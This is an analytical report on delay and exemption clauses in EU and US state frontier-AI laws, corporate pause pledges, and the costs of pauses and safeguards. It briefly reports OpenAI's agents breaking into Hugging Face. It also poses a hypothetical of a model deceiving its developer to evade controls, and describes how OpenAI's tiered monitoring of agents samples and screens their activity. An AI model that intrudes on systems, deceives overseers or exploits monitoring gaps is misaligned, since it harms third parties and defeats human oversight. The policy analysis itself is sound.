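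AI developers came closest to a voluntary pause in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused some work under public pressure and Anthropic paused less. Neither company was obliged to act on a problem the other had found. In February, Anthropic had already softened its own pledge to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

That year's calls to slow down added political support and the aim of international coordination. The frontier companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Forlini describes a public letter in which safety experts called for coordination between countries. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said it was important to start building tools for this. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, coordination across the industry and global cooperation.

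His first proposal would fill a gap in the voluntary scheme, because a company is more likely to pause if it trusts that its rivals have paused too. An evaluator with an employee's access could confirm that a run had stopped without revealing the company's plans to competitors. The evaluators who entered OpenAI in November do not have that task.

A pause required by US law looked unlikely in 2026, because President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes". He and China's president, Xi Jinping, did agree to share information about the dangers of AI. That exchange could include the warning that Alaga and Schuett's scheme depends on, but it would not require developers in either country to stop.

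## Delay clauses

A delay clause postpones the date when a rule applies, when a regulator can enforce it, or when existing models must comply. A law on AI may take years to apply in full, while a developer can restart training or release a new model within weeks. Each of the four kinds of delay clause leaves the regulator with different powers.

### Four kinds of delay

The simplest delay clause sets a later start date. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers have no duties under the Act until then, and the state's attorney general cannot later use it to penalise them for what they did in 2026.

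A law can also impose a duty before anyone has the power to enforce it. In the EU, developers have had duties for new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. A developer that ignored its duties during that year broke the law but faced no immediate penalty.

Some laws give companies extra time to comply for models already on the market. During that time, a regulator can act against a company's new model but not its old one, even if both have the same fault.

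Finally, lawmakers can postpone a date they have already set. By then, some companies have spent money preparing for the old date, and others have put off preparing in the hope that it would move.

| Clause | Developer's duty during the delay | What the regulator can do on a day during the delay | When the delay ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later start date | None | Prepare, but not enforce | The duty begins, for new conduct only |
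| Gap before enforcement | Full duty | Advise and persuade | The regulator can act on any breach that continues |
| Extra time for existing models | Full duty for new models, none yet for old ones | Act on new models only | Old models must comply too |
| Postponement | None until the new date | Nothing that depended on the old date | The duty begins, unless lawmakers move the date again |

Once a delay in enforcement ends, a regulator would find it harder to fine a developer for breaches during the delay than for a continuing breach, because courts are wary of retrospective penalties.

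### The EU's dates for models

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in steps. Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to meet transparency and copyright duties when they put a new general-purpose model on the EU market (Commission announcement in PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*). Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained its enforcement powers, including the power under Article 93 to require a model's withdrawal. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

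The US government's order on Fable 5 in June 2026 and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July both happened in the last eight weeks of the year-long gap before enforcement. If the Commission had wanted to restrict Fable 5 in June, it could not have used Article 93.

Some existing models may be retired before their extra time to comply runs out. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance, but it plans to end standard API access in January 2027, so it could retire the model without ever having to comply. Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users and would have to bring it into compliance if it still offers the model in August 2027. Open-weight models released before the cut-off can circulate for much longer, and in 2027 their developers can do little more than write the missing documentation.

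*Article 111*'s clause on existing models has no condition about updates, so a developer could argue that a model it changed substantially in 2026 is still the model it released in 2024. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how much a model's behaviour can change under the same name.

### High-risk uses and the Omnibus

The Act's rules on high-risk systems apply to particular uses of AI, such as hiring, education and border control. If a company builds a hiring tool on a frontier model, the model's developer already has duties for the model. The company that sells the tool has separate duties, meant to address risks such as bias and poor accuracy, and the EU postponed these.

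The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, failed to agree in April 2026 but reached a deal in May, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline it moved.

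| Date | What begins | Concerns | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | Models | None |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those models | Models | None |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent | Uses | New |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models from before August 2025 | Models | None |
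| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring | Uses | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys | Uses | Moved from 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for existing high-risk systems meant for public authorities | Uses | None |

A less visible change widens the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market, which stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. The original wording, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 111*, exempted only systems on the market before 2 August 2026. The European Union has now tied that cut-off to the date when the high-risk duties begin, so it also moved by 16 months.

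Under the original text, a hiring tool first sold in October 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. Under the new text, it can stay outside the rules indefinitely if its seller does not change the design. The Omnibus therefore postponed the duties for some systems and may have removed them for others. According to a recital in the law's explanatory introduction, the exemption also covers all later units of the same type and model if one unit was lawfully sold before the cut-off.

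Practices that the Act bans outright get no such protection. The bans that start in December 2026 also apply to systems already on sale.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The original version was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which we count as 19 March. The amendment moved the date to 1 January 2027, so the governor apparently signed the postponement eight days after the original start date. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the delay gives developers more time to assess their duties, whose scope the amendment also changed.

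New York gives existing models little special treatment. A large developer's published safety framework must cover its frontier models, and the developer must report serious incidents with any of them. But it must issue a transparency report only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A model released on 31 December 2026 would need no such report in New York until it was next substantially modified.

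*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois's governor signed a similar law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, and independent audits follow in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Senate passed also delays the duty to publish a safety framework until 1 January 2028. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no later amendment by the House.

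In 2027, Illinois will therefore require a large developer that releases a new model to publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its safety framework, but will not yet require it to have a framework. The delay to the framework duty changes little in practice, because large developers already need a framework in California, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three states use the same core template.

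The audit delay matters more because neither California nor New York requires audits. The developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028 and publish the auditor's report, with permitted redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. If it hires its first auditor late in 2028, the public might not see a report until 2029.

### How many models fit into a delay

Recently, the median time between new models taking the lead at the frontier has been about seven weeks. Dividing the length of a delay by 49 days gives a rough idea of how far the technology may advance during it.

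| Delay | Days | Changes of the leading model |
|---|---|---|
| New York's postponement, from 19 March 2026 | 288 | About 6 |
| EU gap before enforcement | 365 | About 7 |
| EU postponement for high-risk uses such as hiring | 487 | About 10 |
| Illinois, from signature to audits | 544 | About 11 |
| EU extra time for existing models | 730 | About 15 |

These figures count releases and do not measure danger. Some new leading models are only slightly better than the last, and the pace could slow. Hiring tools also change less often than the models they are built on. But anyone who writes a technical standard in 2026 for duties that begin in December 2027 has to anticipate systems built on models about ten releases away.

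### The case for waiting

The best argument for the EU's postponement is that the means of compliance were not ready. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that EU standards bodies write for a law, and regulators presume that a company following it complies. Without one, two companies could test their hiring tools for bias in different ways, and regulators in two countries could disagree about which test was adequate. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late standards and the late creation of national authorities as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

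Illinois faces a similar problem with auditors. MultiState notes that the delay gives the AI safety community about a year and a half to build the expertise and infrastructure needed for audits. An audit by someone who can't recognise a weak safety test could be worse than none, because the public might trust the result.

This argument applies to some duties more than others. A company doesn't need a European standard to report an accident, keep records or name a contact for regulators. The argument also depends on governments using the extra time. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. It says only that standards should be ready "in due time".

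Governments also wanted time for themselves. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Ireland called for fixed, predictable extensions. It also asked the other countries to consider a German suggestion to give national governments longer to set up their supervisory structures, or a standstill period before infringement proceedings begin.

### What a delay encourages

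Exempting existing systems gives companies a reason to launch before the cut-off. Suppose a company plans to release a hiring tool in January 2028, after a two-month trial with a few customers. If it sold the tool in November 2027 instead, it could avoid the high-risk duties for as long as the design stays the same. It might skip the trial to do so. It could also sell a single unit before the cut-off and then expand, so that the small first stage would exempt the full release.

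Once a system has this protection, its owner has a reason not to improve it, because a significant design change after the cut-off would make the full set of duties apply. The owner may put off a useful repair if regulators might consider it significant.

Tools built on hosted models face a further difficulty, because developers retire those models at a few months' notice. If the hiring company has to switch its tool to a new model in 2028, regulators will have to decide whether the switch is a significant design change. If it is, most such tools will lose their protection within a year or two. If it isn't, a tool could keep its protection through any number of new models.

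A postponement also affects how companies treat the next deadline. Suppose that being ready for August 2026 instead of December 2027 costs a company an extra €1 million, and being unready when the rule takes effect costs €3 million. A company that is sure of the date will prepare. A company that sees a 70% chance of postponement will wait, because waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × €3 million, or €0.9 million. With these invented figures, waiting is cheaper whenever the chance of postponement exceeds two-thirds.

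The companies that waited to prepare were proved right in July 2026. If more companies wait next time, lawmakers will again find the industry unready, which will give them a reason to postpone. The companies that prepared on time will have paid for work that their competitors could put off.

### Evidence from power plants

Environmental law offers decades of evidence on rules that treat old and new sources of pollution differently. Stavins's *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2005, published 2006) defines these as rules whose standards depend on when a plant or product entered service. The most common form, grandfathering, exempts older units or holds them to a weaker standard.

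There are respectable reasons for grandfathering. Installing pollution controls in a new plant is often cheaper in the short term than adding them to an old one. Hsu (2006) reports in *What's Old Is New* that supporters also considered it unfair to change the rules after an owner had invested. The Cato Institute adds that spreading out the costs reduces political opposition, so a law that spares existing plants may pass where a stricter one would fail. But it also points out that pollution harms people's health regardless of the age of its source.

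Stavins's (2005) research review, *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, found that such rules led owners to delay replacing old equipment, which raised the total cost of reducing pollution. In some cases, the rules also slowed environmental progress.

Under the US New Source Review programme, an old power plant could lose its exemption if its owner modified it enough. In Grist's *Moving beyond vintage-differentiated regulation*, Stavins describes long legal disputes over whether maintenance had crossed that line. Owners put off maintenance, which made the plants less reliable. He concludes that the programme discouraged investment in cleaner technology and so left air quality worse than it would otherwise have been.

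The comparison with power plants is close for high-risk AI systems, because the EU's protection also ends with a significant change, but it is weaker for hosted frontier models. A power plant can run for decades, while developers retire most hosted models within a few years. New plants are also usually cleaner than old ones, but a new AI model may be more dangerous because it can do more. An old chatbot is unlikely to help attackers as much as the latest cyber model. The main danger from old systems is that known errors, biases and security flaws persist in those used for decisions about jobs or medical care.

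### Evidence from medical devices

The EU's rules on medical devices show how one extension can lead to another. The EU adopted stricter rules in 2017 and planned to apply them from May 2020, then postponed them by a year because of the pandemic. Many devices approved under the old rules could stay on sale until May 2024. In 2023, the EU extended that deadline to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for most others. It also extended deadlines under its separate law on diagnostic tests in 2022 and 2024.

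The 2023 extension responded to real problems. There were too few notified bodies (the organisations that certify devices), and many manufacturers were not ready. Without more time, hospitals could have lost devices that patients needed. Enforcing a deadline in such a situation may do more harm than extending it, so companies can expect the regulator to extend it.

In 2023, lawmakers attached conditions to the extra time. Manufacturers generally had to apply for certification by May 2024 and sign an agreement with a notified body by September 2024. A manufacturer that did neither lost its protection years before the final deadline. Manufacturers also could not significantly change the device or its purpose, and the device could not pose an unacceptable risk.

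The AI Act could face the same shortage of certifiers. The Omnibus lets notified bodies that already certify other products assess high-risk AI systems for 18 months from 27 July 2026, under certain conditions. That arrangement ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. If too few bodies have qualified under the AI Act by then, companies will have good reason to ask for another extension.

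### How to draft a delay

Every delay, including the protection for existing systems, should end on a date set in the law. The EU did this for systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if they never change, but it set no such date for a private employer's hiring tool. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties once standards were available, or on a final date if they were late, but the EU adopted fixed dates. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, though it may arrive before the standards do. Lawmakers could allow individual extensions for companies that have already applied for certification, so that a hospital does not lose a useful system because its supplier is waiting for a certifier.

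Duties that don't depend on standards can begin first. Illinois requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027, a year before the audits begin. A law could also require companies to register high-risk systems, report serious incidents and keep logs during the delay. Regulators would then know which systems exist and who is responsible for them before the main duties begin. Milestones like those for medical devices would also show early whether companies were preparing.

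**Early powers to investigate.** A regulator may need time before it can impose fines fairly, but it can ask questions sooner. The EU could have let the Commission demand documents and respond to serious dangers from August 2025, while delaying fines until August 2026. The Commission would have needed trained staff a year earlier, and might not have had them.

**An earlier cut-off for existing systems.** If only systems already on sale when lawmakers publish a proposal qualify for protection, companies can't gain by rushing products out afterwards. Companies could object that a proposal is not yet law and may change. Lawmakers could respond by giving later products a short fixed period to comply.

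The law should define in advance which updates are major enough to end a system's protection. New York requires each large developer to describe how it decides when a modified model needs a new report, which lets the developer set its own threshold. Clearer triggers would be a new underlying model, access to new tools, a new purpose or weaker safeguards. Security patches and tighter safeguards should not count, or companies would have a reason to delay them, just as owners of old power plants have a reason to delay repairs. If a large patch also changes how the system behaves, the regulator could let the company install it immediately and decide afterwards whether the protection has ended.

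## Exemption clauses

An exemption clause can last as long as the law that contains it, whereas a delay clause usually expires. The laws of the EU, California, New York and Illinois exempt developers, models or uses on six grounds: the developer's size, the computing power used in training, the stage of development, the form of release, the type of user, and an emergency. New York and Illinois largely followed California's SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

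### Size and computing power

California's heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines these as frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" the year before. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report. An analysis by the California State Assembly points out that the bill sets no particular standards for this report. The penalties section covers only large developers, so a smaller one that concealed a fatal incident would break the law but owe no fine under it.

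Revenue is easy to check but is a weak indicator of danger. A start-up that has raised $5 billion and sells nothing is not a large developer. New York's original act, which defined large developers by computing power, would have been more likely to include it. The amendment replaced computing power with revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 does not become a large developer until January 2028.

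All three states define a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. In California, the model must have been trained "using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point ...". A common estimate is six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with a trillion parameters would exceed this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

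The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25. A general-purpose model above it is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but its developer can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, whereas the three states' laws do not cover models below their threshold.

Compute is a convenient test because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But better training methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in three years by one that takes about 1.25 × 10^25, and no state duty would apply to the new model. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

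### Research, testing and internal use

Under SB 53, giving a model to outsiders "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model" does not count as deploying it, so the developer needn't publish a transparency report first. This is sensible, because the report has to summarise risk assessments that outside testers may help to make. The Illinois General Assembly added "researching" to the permitted purposes. The word "primary" is the weak point, since a developer could describe a rollout stage with 1,000 customers as an evaluation.

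The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also exempts the state's accredited universities from the whole act "to the extent such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research". It exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium, without that limit. Neither exemption expires or requires anyone to be notified.

The EU's AI Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Internal use is harder to classify. A company that has an unreleased model write code for its products is doing more than research, so there is a good argument that these exclusions don't apply. The counterargument is that most of the Act's duties for models begin when a developer puts a model on the market.

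State law is clearer about internal use. A large developer's safety framework must cover it, and the developer must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months.

### Open weights

Article 53 of the AI Act exempts "providers of AI models that are released under a free and open-source licence" from preparing technical documentation for regulators and information for companies that build on the model, provided they publish the weights and details of the model's architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

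The state laws have no exemption for open weights. SB 53's definition of deployment includes making a model available for "modification" and "copying", which fits publishing weights well. The larger gap is for those who download the weights, because a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used enough computing power to cross the threshold. A company that uses a thousandth of that power to remove the safeguards from a downloaded frontier model has no duties under SB 53.

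### Defence and emergencies

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", a clause reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. The exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. According to a recital that Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, the Act applies if someone later uses such a system for policing or humanitarian work, and whoever does so should ensure that the system complies.

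National security, which is exempt, can be hard to distinguish from public security, which is not. An article on Verfassungsblog warns that this will cause legal uncertainty and that a future court ruling could narrow the exemption to match earlier EU case law.

California's SB 53, unlike New York's act, does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal body. A federal agency and a developer could therefore agree on secrecy terms that override the duty to publish.

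Article 46 of the AI Act lets a national authority allow a high-risk system onto the market before its conformity assessment is complete, "for exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health". The permission is temporary, and the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states. In urgent cases, police and civil protection services can use a system before requesting permission. If the authority refuses, they must stop using it and discard the results. The state laws need no equivalent because they don't require approval before release.

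### Five hard cases

The table assumes that the developer is large and that all the duties have taken effect. Other laws, such as those on computer crime, may still apply where the laws in the table do not.

| Case | Law | Demand information? | Restrict the model? | Impose a fine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model causes harm during internal testing | EU | Doubtful, beyond notice that a model bound for the market has crossed 10^25 | Doubtful | Doubtful, except for failing to give that notice |
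| | States | Yes: risk summaries, and a report if the harm meets the definition of an incident | No | For failing to report or breaking its own framework, not for the harm itself |
| A developer publishes a frontier model's weights | EU | Yes | Yes, but mainly further supply | Yes |
| | States | Yes: a transparency report | No | For missing or misleading documents |
| A developer sells a model only to a defence ministry | EU | Probably not, while the use is exclusively military | Probably not | Probably not |
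| | States | Yes, with redactions; in California a federal contract may override this | No | Yes, unless such a contract conflicts |
| A model falls just below the compute threshold | EU (10^25) | Yes, and the Commission can still designate it as a systemic risk | Yes | Yes |
| | States (10^26) | No | No | No |
| A developer distils a small model from a large one | EU | Yes, if the small model is general-purpose | Yes | Yes |
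| | States | Probably not | No | Probably not |

None of the state laws gives an official the power to withdraw a model. New York and Illinois forbid large developers from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the specific penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of the minimum revenue that qualifies a developer as large. The attorney general can seek larger penalties for other violations.

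Internal testing can cause serious harm that developers don't have to report. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* sets the same threshold for catastrophic risk as California and New York, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If a model under test broke into another company and caused $100 million in damage but no injuries, the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, and only if that deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. In the EU, an accidental escape would probably not count as a test in real-world conditions, because that term refers to deliberate field trials.

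The EU's defence exclusion refers to AI systems, while the Commission's powers over frontier developers concern models. A ministry's targeting software is clearly exempt, but the general-purpose model inside it may not be, especially if the developer also sells that model to civilians. If the ministry is the only customer, the Commission would have a weak case, because the Act leaves national security to the member states. The US state laws exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definition of catastrophic risk, but not the activity of any other government, so a sale to a French ministry would get no special treatment.

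In the distillation case, suppose a developer trains a 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, all generated by a trillion-parameter model. Training the small model takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly 1% of the states' threshold. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, which adds another 2 × 10^25 operations.

The states count the compute used in the original training run and in any modifications of an existing model. When a small new model is trained on a larger model's answers, the larger model's training fits neither category, so the small model is probably exempt. A recital to the AI Act also counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which would put the same small model over the EU's threshold. If the large model had written only a tenth of the text, the total would be about 3 × 10^24 operations, and the Commission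 would have to rely on its power to designate the model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) handles distillation better because it covers distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". However, a group inside OpenAI decides unclear cases. California also may not be able to enforce this coverage for a model below the state's compute threshold, since state law requires the framework to cover only frontier models.

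### Proof and notice

In US law, the government generally has to prove each element of a violation, while a party that relies on an exception has to prove that it applies. Where a statute places an exemption can therefore decide a case. New York's compute threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the attorney general must prove that a model crossed it, using records that the developer holds. The university exemption has its own section, so a university would have to show that its work was academic research. In the EU, a developer whose model is above the compute threshold has to argue that it should be exempt from the systemic-risk duties.

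A regulator also can't question an exemption unless it knows that a developer is relying on it. No state requires a developer to declare that its model falls below the threshold. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed statements, but a company missing from the list could be either exempt or breaking the law. California's legislature recognised part of the problem and told the Department of Technology to favour definitions that outsiders can verify.

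The states handle redactions better. A developer that removes a trade secret or security detail from a published document must normally describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

### Does activity move into the exempt category?

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the rate cut to 400. This was legal, and the US government rewrote the rule a year later. A company can redesign a product to fall below a numerical limit within weeks, while the government may need a year to respond.

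There is much less evidence that exemptions in the frontier model laws change what developers do. Companies keep some of their strongest models internal, but they have commercial and safety reasons for this, and there is no public proof that an exemption caused it. It is still a prediction that developers will stop training just below 10^26 operations, distil models to avoid duties or relabel customers as evaluators.

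In California, a large developer has little reason to sell a weaker model to avoid the rules, because it would only save some paperwork and avoid a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. A company just behind the frontier has more to gain from staying below the threshold, because it may have few staff to handle compliance. The EU's fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover give companies a stronger motive, but the Commission's power to designate models makes avoidance less reliable. The most plausible form of avoidance in the EU seems to be moving risky work into a long internal phase, since a developer that already planned to use the model internally would lose little by doing so.

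### Exemptions that companies grant themselves

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows OpenAI to lower its requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information that supports this claim.

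OpenAI reasons that its safeguards achieve less once a similar model is available without them. If criminals can already get an attack plan from a rival's model, refusing the same request mainly inconveniences OpenAI's legitimate users.

An obvious objection to this clause is that it lets the least careful company set the standard. If every developer had the clause, one reckless release would let all the others weaken their safeguards to just above that developer's level. Each could claim that its own change added little risk, but attackers would gain several models to choose from, and would still have the others if the first developer repaired or withdrew its model. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

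Under a less-discussed part of the framework, OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models when they decide whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. A rival's behaviour can therefore influence a release without the public announcement that the formal clause requires.

In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

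Critics reply that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close, because a company is then most tempted to continue. Under the new policy, this is when the promise no longer applies. Anthropic's argument also depends on its own estimate of its lead and of how much safer it is than its competitors. The partial pauses of summer 2026 show that one company can stop some work for weeks without waiting for the rest of the industry, but a year-long pause would be a much harder test of Anthropic's argument.

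California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer can change the framework first. It then has 30 days from the change to publish the new version and a justification. It could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. Requiring developers to publish changes before relying on them, except changes that only strengthen safeguards, would close this gap.

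### Why have exemptions at all?

Compliance has fixed costs. If they total $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 10% for one that earns $20 million. A law that applies to companies of every size could therefore protect the largest developers from competition. California's legislature wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, which may require new legislation.

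The case for exempting researchers is that academic groups find flaws developers miss, and few have lawyers to prepare filings. Security teams responding to an attack can't wait months for an assessment of the tool that would stop it, but giving vetted teams access to the tool can meet much of this need without exempting its developer. Armed forces have good reason to keep their systems' abilities secret, but that justifies confidential reporting more than no reporting.

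These arguments support lighter duties better than full exemption. The states' rules on incident reports are already a useful model. They let a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's if the state has approved that standard as at least equally strict. The developer must declare that it is doing so, and any breach of the federal standard then counts as a breach of state law. New York also requires copies of the reports, and Illinois accepts only federal rules that include independent audits.

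Lawmakers could apply the same approach to other exemptions. A developer that trains a model with more than a tenth of the compute threshold could file a one-page notice stating the amount of compute used, the source of any distilled data and the exemption it relies on. Defence suppliers could file theirs with an official who has security clearance. Regulators would learn which exemptions developers rely on, and a false notice would be easier to prove than a hidden training run.

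An exemption should expire unless the developer renews it. New York's disclosure statements last at most two years and Illinois's one year, and either period would suit exemptions. Some events should end an exemption sooner, such as a university licensing its model to a company or a ministry passing a military system to the police.

Every exempt developer should keep some duties, which could include reporting serious incidents, protecting the weights from theft, keeping records of training and avoiding false statements about risk. The threshold for reporting an incident should be lower than $1 billion in damage, or the break-in in the earlier example would still go unreported. Each added duty brings back some of the burden that the exemption was meant to remove, so a small laboratory might only have to file a yearly form and report problems by phone.

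## Who bears the costs

A yearly notice costs a developer little, but delaying, monitoring or withdrawing a model can be expensive. The company or official who makes the decision rarely bears the full cost. The costs come in four kinds.

| Cost | Who pays first | Who may pay in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The developer, through lost sales, and users who would have benefited | Investors, and anyone the model would have helped indirectly |
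| Safeguards | The developer, and users whose harmless requests fail | Investors, or customers through higher prices |
| Interruption | Users and deployers who relied on the model | Deployers' own customers, or the developer if it pays refunds |
| Harm not prevented | The victims | The developer, a deployer, an insurer or taxpayers, if a court or government makes them pay |

### Waiting

A developer keeps paying for computers while a model's release is on hold. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has agreed to spend $252 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". (An S-1 is the document a company files before it sells shares to the US public.) Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation* reports that $69.8 billion of the company's infrastructure commitments falls due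 in the year from 30 September 2026, or about $190 million a day. A pause wastes only part of this, because the servers can do other work.

Delaying a release also reduces the developer's sales. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If those models had been late, some customers would have bought an older one, but others would have gone to a competitor. OpenAI said in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but gave no amount.

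Anthropic also bore the cost of giving the first defenders up to $100 million in free use of Claude Mythos Preview, and later of a $35 million credit fund. Both figures are the company's own. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* reports a gross margin of 85%. At that margin, $100 million of credits would cost Anthropic about $15 million to serve, though it might have sold that computing power to others.

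A delayed release deprives the public of whatever the model would have done in the meantime. Companies patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, or about 100 a day. Assuming a better model would raise that pace by half, a 50-day delay would leave about 2,500 flaws open for longer, though it would also keep the better model from attackers during that time.

Most businesses may lose little when the strongest model is delayed. International Business Times' *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground* cites data from 70,000 companies showing that Fable 5 accounted for only about 11% of their spending on Anthropic's tools more than two months after its release. Miles Clements, a partner at Accel, which has invested in Anthropic, said that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier". A patient whose treatment depends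 on research that the model would have sped up could lose much more, and would probably never know how much. There appears to be no published estimate of the public's losses from the delays of 2026.

### Monitoring and other safeguards

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If those models use 100 units, the monitors use another 20, or a sixth of the combined total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates this as a fifth of a computing cluster. If monitored work took up 30% of a company's computing power, the monitors would add only 6% to the total.

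OpenAI produced the estimate itself and says the cost varies substantially between workloads. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how the company limits this cost. Lightweight detectors screen most activity, and a more expensive AI reviewer examines what they flag, along with a random 5% of the rest. An agent then investigates the cases that still look suspicious. The largest training runs and internal coding work skip the cheap first screening, so monitoring them probably costs more than average.

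A spokesperson told The Register that OpenAI would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to customers, according to eWeek. Investors would therefore pay at first, though customers could still pay indirectly if OpenAI cut prices less than it otherwise would. Competition makes this difficult, since OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. A rival that skipped monitoring could undercut them both, which is an argument for requiring every frontier developer to do it.

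Other safeguards already take up users' time. A programmer whose harmless request triggers a classifier has to reword it, switch to a weaker model or apply for trusted access.

### What 18 days without Fable 5 cost

Anthropic has published no figure for the revenue it lost during the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. In its prospectus, the company lists the episode as a risk to its reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warns of "material revenue losses" there, but in reference to the government's actions in February, which included a presidential order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's models.

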